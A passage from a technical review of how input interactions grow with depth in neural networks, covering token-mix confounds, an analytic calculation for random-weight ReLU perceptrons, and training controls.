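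Li and colleagues used an unusual setting, scoring each prediction against the token three positions ahead instead of the next one. For next-token prediction with a different disturbance, they found a smaller positive score for content words, which also came from the mix of tokens. The undisturbed models predicted more of the content words correctly in the math solutions, so the disturbance could make more correct predictions wrong. When the researchers separated the words a model predicted correctly from those it didn't, and gave each group the same weight in both texts, the score was close to zero in all five models tested.

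Every layer in a single interaction curve usually processes the same tokens, so the mix of tokens can't by itself make the curve rise. It can affect where the average curve peaks and make the curves for two tasks differ. A comparison of easy and hard questions, such as the one by Csordás and colleagues, could be confounded in a similar way because models get fewer of the hard ones right.

The choice of tokens can also create differences before the first layer. "Walk" and "walking" have different input vectors, so if an experiment counted them as one word, a model could partly separate nouns from verbs without using context. Houghton and colleagues therefore treat them as separate words. The interaction share at the input was between 0.0009 and 0.0088, close to the expected value of zero.

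### Networks with random weights

Measuring interactions in a network with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of their growth with depth occurs without training. In a convolutional network, for example, this would include growth from expanding receptive fields.

For a very wide perceptron with ReLU units, we can calculate the curve. Take two inputs that are each −1 or 1, random weights centred on zero, and no added constants. If the activation vectors for two different inputs have cosine similarity ρ at one layer, their similarity at the next is

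(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π.

Let ρ₁ be the similarity when the two cases differ in one input, and ρ₂ the similarity when they differ in both. The interaction share is then

(1 − 2ρ₁ + ρ₂) / (3 − 2ρ₁ − ρ₂).

At the input, ρ₁ is 0 and ρ₂ is −1, so the share is zero. Applying the formulas layer by layer gives:

| Layer | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ₁ | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
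| ρ₂ | −1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Interaction share | 0% | 15% | 20% | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| Interaction as a fraction of squared activation length | 0% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 5.2% |

In an untrained network, the interaction share rises at every layer and approaches one third as more layers are added. The same interaction shrinks after the first layer when measured against the full length of the activations. The activations for different inputs also become more alike, so neither growing similarity nor a growing share is evidence of learning in such a network.

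The perceptrons that Rahimimovassagh and colleagues trained on proteins are the closest match to this calculation. Their networks have four input positions and limited width, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but part of the rise in their interaction shares may well occur without training. Measuring the interaction shares in the same perceptrons before training would show how much of the rise does.

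The calculation does not carry over to transformers. The residual stream carries the original inputs past every layer, which keeps additive effects large. Attention in an untrained transformer also tends to spread almost evenly over the available tokens, and an even average creates no interactions. The share would therefore probably grow more slowly in transformers. The experiments by Arora et al., Yan et al. and Houghton et al. would be fairly easy to repeat with random weights. The Pythia-1B snapshots in the table come close to this control, and the peak in synergy was missing at the earliest training steps.

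A difference between a trained and a random network shows that training changed the curve, but not how. Training can raise the interaction share by enlarging some activations more than others, sharpening attention, removing irrelevant effects or preparing the output. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would separate the effect of larger weights from that of learned structure, because it would preserve the weights' sizes but destroy the structure they form.

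Changing the task while keeping a trained network is often more informative than testing a random network. Arora and colleagues do this with their control prompts, and Yan and colleagues use a similar control, their dice model, which is a separately trained network. In both cases, the interaction stayed small when the correct answer didn't require it, which a test on a random network could not have shown.
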